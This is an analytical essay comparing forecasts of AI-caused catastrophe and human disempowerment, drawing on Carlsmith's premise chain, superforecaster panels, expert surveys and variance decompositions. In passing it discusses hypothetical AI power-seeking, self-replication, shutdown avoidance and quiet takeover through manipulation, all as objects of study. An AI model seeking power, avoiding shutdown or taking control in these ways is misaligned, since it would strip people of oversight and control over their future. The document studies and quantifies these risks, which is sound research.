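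Cappelen and colleagues' formula already uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, so a careful user would have allowed for this. Grossi's example shows how easily someone who enters 50% by default can overlook it.

A list of survival stories may also be incomplete. Grossi considers adding a fifth layer for all the stories nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of failing, the total halves to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the total falls to 0.4%. Nobody can know how many unknown stories there are, so this layer could justify almost any reduction. Trying one form of protection can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that a scare leads to a ban, AI research loses its funding and a powerful system emerges anyway, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling it. Multiplying the chances that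 each layer fails misses this effect unless the analyst also considers what people did while trying to make the earlier layers work.

### Comparing with past cases

Analysts can estimate how often asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions happen by counting past events. Nothing like AI disempowerment has happened before, but analysts can sometimes break a new kind of disaster into familiar parts. Beard and colleagues describe two groups that estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both groups used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape containment, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

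Near misses can help analysts estimate a risk when the record is short. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, there is a 67% chance of no impact in a century. Someone who counted only impacts might then conclude that the danger was zero. Counting the asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate.

With AI, the harder problem is deciding which cases are similar. Suppose the world has had ten disasters costing over a trillion dollars, and none disempowered humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, would put the chance that the next such disaster disempowers humanity at 1 in 12, or about 8%. But none of those ten disasters involved an opponent. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

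Another possible comparison is with the rise of humans, which left chimpanzees with almost no control over their future. Applying the same rule to that single case gives 67% instead of 8%, a difference that comes entirely from the choice of cases. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

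The historical record is also biased evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. This matters less for disempowerment, since people could still know they had been disempowered.

### Using ranges in place of single values

Forecasters who aren't sure whether a step deserves 10% or 90% can enter a range and have a computer try many combinations of values. Bates did this for a chain of conditional probabilities in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

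A three-step example shows how ranges can produce results like these. Suppose each step has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally likely and each step independent of the others. Of the eight combinations, one has a risk of 73%, three have a risk of 8.1%, and four have risks below 1%. The average is 12.5%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the worst combination. This is why Bates warns that "means are misleading".

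The right summary depends on the question. The ordinary average of 12.5% is the correct estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because about 125 of 1,000 futures drawn this way would end in one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the eight risks together and takes the eighth root, gives 2.7%. Some of the debate over Bates's essay was about whether to use this kind of average. The spread is more useful for deciding what to study. Bates urges funders to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, because knowing the average risk doesn't help much in choosing precautions.

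The result also depends on treating the steps as independent. If all three steps have the same cause, so that they are all at 90% or all at 10%, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%, and half of all worlds have a risk of 73%. Soares's objection therefore still applies when analysts enter ranges, unless the model also links the steps. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges too. He found that it narrowed his spread of 1% to 40% somewhat, but noted that it missed some of the correlations.

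### Pooling several people's guesses

Beard and colleagues found that surveys were the main method for predicting existential risk from AI. Averaging survey answers can cancel out individual errors if people judge independently, but it doesn't remove errors they share. Specialists who attend the same conferences may share many. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. Beard and colleagues rated structured methods like Delphi above ordinary surveys and wanted researchers to use them more for AI.

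Track records are of limited help here. Organizers can give more weight to superforecasters, but superforecasters were significantly less accurate on questions more than 12 months ahead, and nobody has a track record of predicting human disempowerment. Prediction markets pay people for accurate bets, which works poorly for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

When analysts combine several people's estimates, the order of the calculation can change the answer. Suppose three people estimate the two steps in a chain, and their credences are 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. Multiplying each person's credences gives 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median result is 9%. Taking the median for each step first gives 50% and 50%, and multiplying those gives 25%, almost three times as much.

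## How far apart are expert forecasts of AI catastrophe, and have they converged?

Researchers can also ask people for one overall probability of AI catastrophe, and the answers range from about 0.1% to 20% or more. (The forecasting company Good Judgment instead asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises one at a time.) Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on how capable AI will become, but there is little evidence that they now agree on how likely catastrophe is.

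### The 2026 expert panel

The newest figures come from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The organizers asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. Panelists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans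 at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes a particular scenario, so neither is an overall estimate. If these were the only two scenarios, someone who accepted both medians and gave rapid progress a 30% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 4.4%. Someone who gave it a 60% chance would put the risk at 6.8%.

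Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Evaluations of AI systems don't test whether disasters would escalate that far.

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic about this than experts, with a median forecast of 70% compared with 62%, while the public's median was 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for the larger catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether experts and superforecasters have converged on that. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress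 Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the next survey, which was about the benefits of AI.

Other 2026 surveys are harder to compare with these forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. We can't convert this preference into a probability, because one researcher might want to slow down because of a 2% risk while another accepts a 10% risk for the benefits.

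Surveys can also go out of date within months. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says the recent incidents involving loss of control of frontier models all happened after the survey closed. She is sure they would have influenced the answers.

### Agreement about capability

The clearest convergence is in forecasts of AI's importance. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies' effects on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.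 The gap between the groups fell by about half because the superforecasters raised their forecasts more than the experts did.

The groups also had similar expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

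Forecasters can agree on this and still disagree about the risk. In an earlier study, two groups gave almost the same chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 100.

### The Persuasion Tournament

That study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in several risks, between June and October 2022. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Accuracy about events in 2100 is hard to reward, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully now, but it can't show whether the group as a whole is right.

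The medians for AI were far apart.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

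Whether the gap is larger or smaller for later dates depends on how one measures it. For the first event, the experts' median forecast is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 0.3 to about 10.

The superforecasters and the experts seem to have disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and to have had fairly similar views on how likely one would be to nearly wipe out humanity. Dividing each group's 2100 median for near-extinction in the table by its median for mass death gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This is only a rough guide, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The ratio also concerns near-extinction, whereas Carlsmith's untested step concerns disempowerment.

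### Eight weeks of argument

The gap may exist because some participants barely engaged with the other side's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a smaller study in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI. The institute found the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

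Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, debated online and by video call, and looked for observations that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which the institute considers moderate evidence against the idea that people disagree because they haven't listened. It is weaker evidence about disagreement in the tournament, because the participants here were few, selected, and had agreed to spend weeks on the subject.

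The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecasts. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the debate.

The skeptics and the concerned participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that many tasks would still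 require people.

The institute identifies four other sources of disagreement:

- How soon AI will far exceed human ability in every relevant area
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- Whether killing everyone would remain hard for an advanced AI system
- How well society will respond

The last two belong to the untested disempowerment step.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. But the concerned group also said that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Each side could therefore accuse the other of relying on a long chain of steps, as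 with Soares's objection to Carlsmith.

### What would change their minds

Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said a real demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. Concerned participants said they would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding.

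METR's 2026 assessment of rogue deployments bears on part of this question.

Apart from this question, the two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence. The skeptics' top questions concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many common measures of AI progress mattered less to both. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds.

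The institute calculates that resolving even one of the best cruxes should narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by only about 1.2 percentage points. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose a skeptic at 0.12% would rise to 20% if evaluators reported a certain result. That skeptic can give the result at most a 0.6% chance, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%.

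So the groups could still converge, but each would have to see something it considers very unlikely. A finding that skeptics already think could well happen can't justify a large change in their forecasts.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of people who publish at major AI conferences. In 2023, 2,778 researchers responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large probabilities, which raised the mean, so the median better represents the typical respondent.

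ML researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe has hardly moved. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, in both 2016 and 2022. It also mentions that another team got 2% for a similar question. Estimates of timing have changed more. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

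One explanation is that researchers think the risk depends little on when such systems arrive. Another is that 5% is a convenient answer for people who consider the outcome unlikely but possible. The medians are consistent with both. A later round surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

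Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the 2023 question before the event. People who attend an event about AI risk aren't typical of AI researchers, and the organizers also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from. Individual researchers quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) give figures from "greater than 10%" to 70%, for different periods and under different conditions.

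### How wording changes the answer

Some critics think that merely asking researchers about extinction biases the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the AI Impacts questions promote the idea of an existential threat, and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential risk was not a leading concern.

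The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening. Answers to an open-ended question show what people think of first, but not what probability they would give to something they didn't mention.

AI Impacts used four versions of its question in 2023 to check for wording effects. It reports in its *FAQ* that the median was 5% on three of them and 10% on the other, and argues that the finding is robust. This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't turn 5% into 50%. But one version asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was no lower than those of most versions without a time limit. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit.

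Question format can have a much larger effect on people who have never thought about the subject. In one comparison, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one format and 1 in 15 million with another. The formats differed in their example probabilities and in whether people answered in percentages or odds, and either difference could have caused the gap.

Forecasting specialists have problems with wording too. Some LEAP questions ask forecasters to predict what panelists will conclude later, which can differ from their own view of what will happen. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance and expects everyone to agree afterward on whether it happened. Another is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of panelists will call it rapid. Asked what share of panelists will call progress rapid, both should answer 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute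 revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had misreported a question framed this way.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasts also differ in what they count as a catastrophe, which can be harder to notice. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those estimates are far higher than the 2026 panel's 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress, but the Delphi study defined catastrophe broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives its definition as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina's losses would meet the financial threshold.

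Two imagined futures show how much the definitions differ. In one, AI causes a disaster that kills a billion people within a year, and the survivors recover. In the other, AI systems permanently take control of the world without killing anyone.

| What forecasters had to predict | A billion deaths, then recovery | Permanent loss of control, no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel and tournament: more than 10% of people die within five years | Counts | Doesn't count |
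| Tournament: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| 2023 collaboration: extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Grace and colleagues: extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Doesn't count | Counts if severe enough |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy | Counts | Probably counts |

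The organizers of the 2023 collaboration considered a broader definition, close to Toby Ord's, that included a dystopia with no way out. They dropped that part because they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether it had happened. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger.

That was a reasonable choice for a forecasting question, but it leaves out much of what Carlsmith means by disempowerment. Only one of the five definitions, from Grace and colleagues, mentions disempowerment directly. A forecast of mass death therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk of disempowerment.

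The disagreement almost disappeared when the collaboration's organizers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their estimate for existential catastrophe in that period. They must therefore have expected most of the harm to come later, or to be less severe than extinction or collapse. Because the organizers changed the period and the definition at once, we can't tell from the medians which change mattered more.

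### Can short-range accuracy settle the matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, compared the groups' accuracy on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

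Neither group had an overall advantage in accuracy, which weakens both the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their record and the case for trusting the specialists because they understand the technology. The comparison covers specialists in all the tournament's subjects, so it doesn't establish how accurate the people most worried about AI were.

The check gives almost no direct evidence about which group is right on catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the AI experts gave 99.65%, so if no such catastrophe happens by then, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 1.003 to 1. If none happens by 2100, the ratio will still be only about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought a catastrophe by then was unlikely. A catastrophe by 2100 would favor the experts by nearly 6 to 1, but the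 comparison would be of little use by then.

In a comment on the 2023 collaboration, one reader suggested that the concerned group relies on longer arguments because it is predicting something unprecedented, while skeptics can simply point to history. Another reader thought this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one can't persuade people selected for accurate forecasting, that strongly suggests it is wrong too. A history of failed predictions should make people less confident in a new one. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers became known, usually much sooner, and which concerned more familiar events. Their doubts are better evidence against a prediction about AI in 2030 than against one about whether humans could regain control from systems nobody has built.

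Short-range accuracy is more informative about the early steps of the argument. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, and there are signs that forecasters are still doing so. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes. Since the panel's experts consider catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid, forecasters who had been assuming slow progress should raise their estimates. The size of the increase depends on what they think powerful systems would do and how well people would respond.

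## How much of the final estimate do the untested steps carry?

In 2022 and 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for a credence on each of Carlsmith's six premises. These credences show which steps of the argument a forecaster doubts, which an overall forecast of catastrophe doesn't. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's collection of responses to his report, 21 superforecasters took part and Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

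Ten of the 21 superforecasters were also AI experts. They all first worked alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and other superforecasters could add their own judgments. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median estimate for each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 | Carlsmith's credence divided by theirs |
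|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |

The forecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would arrive, that people would have strong reasons to build them and that aligning them would be hard. But they thought it much less likely that the systems would do great damage or that the damage would lead to disempowerment. Multiplying their median estimates gives 0.21%, compared with Carlsmith's 5.1%.

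### Swapping part of the chain

We can find out where that gap comes from by combining one side's credences for the first four premises with the other side's credences for disempowerment and catastrophe.

| Possibility to power-seeking | Disempowerment and catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| Superforecasters | Carlsmith | 4.0% |
| Carlsmith | Superforecasters | 0.27% |
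| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.21% |

Replacing Carlsmith's first four credences hardly changes his total, but replacing his last two divides it by 19, so nearly all of the gap comes from the two steps that no current evaluation tests directly.

The close match on the earlier premises is partly coincidence, though. The forecasters' credences for possibility, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their credence for power-seeking is well under half of his. These differences nearly cancel, so the forecasters put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned systems at 10.4%, and Carlsmith puts it at 13.5%.

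Disempowerment accounts for more of the gap than catastrophe does. Carlsmith's total would fall to 0.64% if he adopted only the forecasters' 5% for disempowerment, and to 2.2% if he adopted only their 40% for catastrophe. He has said he is especially reluctant to defer to them on catastrophe, because it is largely a question of ethics and philosophy. The results as a whole changed his view only somewhat. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does, and the forecasters' written arguments had not changed his mind much.

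The result also depends on which round of forecasts we use. When the forecasters worked alone, their medians were 13.5% for disempowerment and 76.5% for catastrophe. Combining those figures with Carlsmith's first four estimates gives 1.4%, which is well below his total but five times the 0.27% from the final round. Both medians fell afterward, perhaps because the forecasters persuaded one another or because new people joined.

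The forecasters also gave an overall probability for the argument, with a median of 1%, compared with the 0.21% obtained by multiplying the median credences. Part of the gap comes from multiplying medians, but some forecasters were also inconsistent. In the first round, most overall figures were close to the product of that person's six credences, but one forecaster gave 15% overall with credences that multiply to 0.4%. A forecaster with such a gap may be thinking of catastrophes that don't fit the six premises, or may have set some conditional credences too low, which is a symptom of the multiple-stage fallacy.

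If 1% is the better summary of the forecasters' view, they differ from Carlsmith by a factor of five, and the swap can't show which steps produce that smaller gap. Their answers to a separate question also suggest a higher figure. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance, although over a period 130 years longer.

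### How much each step lowers the total

The swap compares two sets of credences, but we might also ask how much of a single estimate the untested steps carry. "Carry" could mean that a step accounts for much of the drop from certainty to the final figure, that changing the step would change that figure a lot, or that analysts disagree about the step. These three meanings give different answers.

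A premise chain starts at 100%, and multiplying by each credence lowers the running total. The number of percentage points a step removes is a poor measure of its effect, because it depends on the order of the steps. In Carlsmith's order, the 40% credence for disempowerment takes the total from 13.5% to 5.4%, a drop of about 8 points. Multiplying by the same 40% first would remove 60 points.

Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. If a premise has credence p and the whole chain has total P, its share of the reduction is

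SHARE = ln(p) / ln(P)

The steps' shares add up to 100% regardless of the order of the steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the disempowerment step's share is ln(0.40) / ln(0.051), or about 31%.

| Premise | Share of Carlsmith's reduction | Share of the superforecasters' reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Incentives | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 30.9% | 8.8% |
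| Power-seeking | 14.5% | 22.5% |
| Disempowerment | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Catastrophe | 1.7% | 14.8% |

Power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe together account for about 47% of Carlsmith's reduction and 86% of the forecasters'. Some tests bear on power-seeking, and without that step the shares are 33% and 63%. The forecasters' lower total therefore depends more on untested steps than Carlsmith's does. This matters to a reader who prefers the lower number because it seems more cautious.

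This measure reflects how doubtful an analyst is about a step, not how little evidence there is for it, so a confident guess gets a small logarithmic share even if the conclusion relies heavily on it. Carlsmith considered catastrophe only briefly, but it accounts for a tiny share of his reduction because he gave it 95%. Soares, in his quick credences, gave disempowerment 95%, so it accounts for only 14% of the reduction from 100% to his total of 69%. If he is wrong about that step and Carlsmith's 40% is right, his total drops to 29%.

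### How far one step can move the total

Changing a credence and recalculating the total avoids that weakness. The superforecasters' median credence for disempowerment was 5%, and Soares gave 95%. With Carlsmith's other five credences fixed, 5% gives a total of 0.6%, and 95% gives 12%.

Because the total is a product, varying any other premise from 5% to 95% would produce the same nineteenfold range. The evidence narrows that range more for some premises than for others. Given what AI systems can now do, someone might reasonably put possibility between 80% and 100%, which gives a total between 6.3% and 7.9%. For disempowerment, no test result excludes either 5% or 95%.

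Tests can still put an upper limit on the total. Carlsmith's first four credences multiply to 13.5%, so his total can't exceed that whatever he believes about the last two premises. If good evidence halved his credence for alignment difficulty, the limit would fall to 6.8%, and varying his credence for disempowerment from 5% to 95% would give a total between 0.3% and 6.1%. But even very worrying results on the first four premises would not set a lower limit, since someone could still think people would almost certainly contain the damage.

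### Where the reviewers disagree

Before Good Judgment's project, Open Philanthropy had asked a range of people to review drafts of Carlsmith's report, and a public table lists the credences of 12 of them. Nine gave an exact figure for every premise. Of the other three, Soares combined several steps, one gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, and one gave some answers only as limits, such as "well below 1%".

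Among the nine, credences in disempowerment range from Thorstad's 0.5% to the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's 95%. Thorstad was skeptical that disempowerment would be permanent, while Kokotajlo doubted that society would respond adequately. Their overall estimates were 0.00002% and 65%, respectively.

To compare the disagreement on different premises, we can take the logarithm of each credence and calculate the variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. With logarithms, the difference between 2% and 4% counts as much as the difference between 40% and 80%, which is appropriate here because either one doubles the final estimate.

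| Premise | Lowest | Median | Highest | Variance of logarithms, all nine | Variance without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 25% | 65% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% | 65% | 80% | 4.65 | 0.32 |
| Power-seeking | 10% | 63% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 50% | 95% | 2.69 | 0.30 |
| Catastrophe | 50% | 90% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

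Across all nine reviewers, the two untested steps, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, make up 88% of the summed variances. This is almost entirely due to Thorstad, who gave them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. Without him, power-seeking has the largest variance, and the two untested steps have about equal variances that make up only 24% of the sum. The same two steps account for 92% of the gap between Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' estimates on a log scale.

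The reviewers disagree about several premises at once, so the swap doesn't show that they agree about the testable premises and disagree only about the rest. They also tend to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Among the eight, the correlation between the log of the product of a person's first three credences and the log of the product of their last three is about 0.6.

The variance for power-seeking also depends heavily on one reviewer, an anonymous software engineer who gave that premise 10%. Leaving out the engineer as well reduces the variance from 0.52 to 0.09. The engineer expected warnings and corrections to prevent very damaging failures, but gave disempowerment 90% if such failures happened anyway. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, also expected people to correct the problem, but gave power-seeking 65% and disempowerment 20%. Multiplying the two credences gives 9% for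 the engineer and 13% for Aschenbrenner. They largely agree about how likely correction is, but differ over whether it would come before or after a trillion dollars of damage.

Other readers also had difficulty with that threshold. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument that uses the reviewers' credences. Participants in a workshop on the model found that a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural halfway stage for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They also found the probability of disempowerment hard to estimate, because the condition it depends on covers very different worlds, including some where people already have aligned systems to defend themselves with and others where a misaligned system appears too fast for any response.

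If we combine power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe into one step, we don't have to decide where to draw the line. Carlsmith's credence that deployed misaligned systems lead to catastrophe is then 25%, and the superforecasters' is 0.5%. The gap between them is still in the later part of the argument, but we can no longer tell how much of the gap concerns the part that nobody can test.

### A survey of people interested in AI risk

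Bates provides a third set of credences, from a survey he ran for the forecasting contest. The 42 respondents came from online communities that discuss AI risk, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts. His questions follow Carlsmith's premises, but they assume that AGI exists, set no deadline, and add a step for the chance that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task.

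The average estimate for disempowerment was 57% in the full sample and 76% among the experts. The totals were 18.7% for the full sample and 29.6% for the experts. Calculated with logarithms, disempowerment accounts for about 62% of the difference between these totals, and the added step for about 23%. Bates concludes that disempowerment explains almost all of the difference, which is a stronger claim than this calculation supports. Replacing only the full sample's 57% with the experts' 76% raises its total to 24.9%, a little more than halfway to the experts' total.

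Even so, disempowerment is by far the largest source of difference in this survey. Bates argues that studying containment would teach people more about whether AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe than studying any other single step. But the experts' greater pessimism doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge because, as he says, people who already find AI very worrying are more likely to put in the time to become experts.

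*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the causes of disagreement about AI into types. For existential risk, it finds that 40% of the causes involve causal models (beliefs about how one thing leads to another), 26% involve forecasts and 19% involve facts. This fits the superforecasters' case better than a simple dispute over test results would, because people can accept the same results and still disagree about what would follow from them.

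### How much weight these calculations can bear

The reviewers and forecasters are few, and they aren't a random sample of experts. Open Philanthropy solicited the reviews and paid for the superforecasters' work, and everyone was responding to the same report. The public table also omits an economist who declined to publish a review in that format. With only nine people, one unusual answer can change which premise appears most disputed, as Thorstad's effect on the variances shows.

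There are also few other estimates to compare them with. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities of its own, and its authors knew of no expert estimates for any of them.

A further problem is that the reviewers' credences are not independent. For any two credences x and y that vary from person to person,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the average over people, and the covariance, cov, is positive if people who give a high x also tend to give a high y. The interactive model leaves out the covariance term, although its creators say it is probably not zero. For example, averaging the nine reviewers' credences for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own credences first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much.

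We therefore can't treat the sum of the six variances as the variance of the reviewers' totals. Excluding Thorstad, the six variances add up to about 1.5, while the variance of the logarithms of the totals is about 3.0. Roughly half of the disagreement about the final number comes from people leaning the same way on several premises, so that half can't be assigned to any single step. An experiment that changed someone's mind about alignment difficulty might also change their credence for disempowerment, even if it didn't test disempowerment directly.

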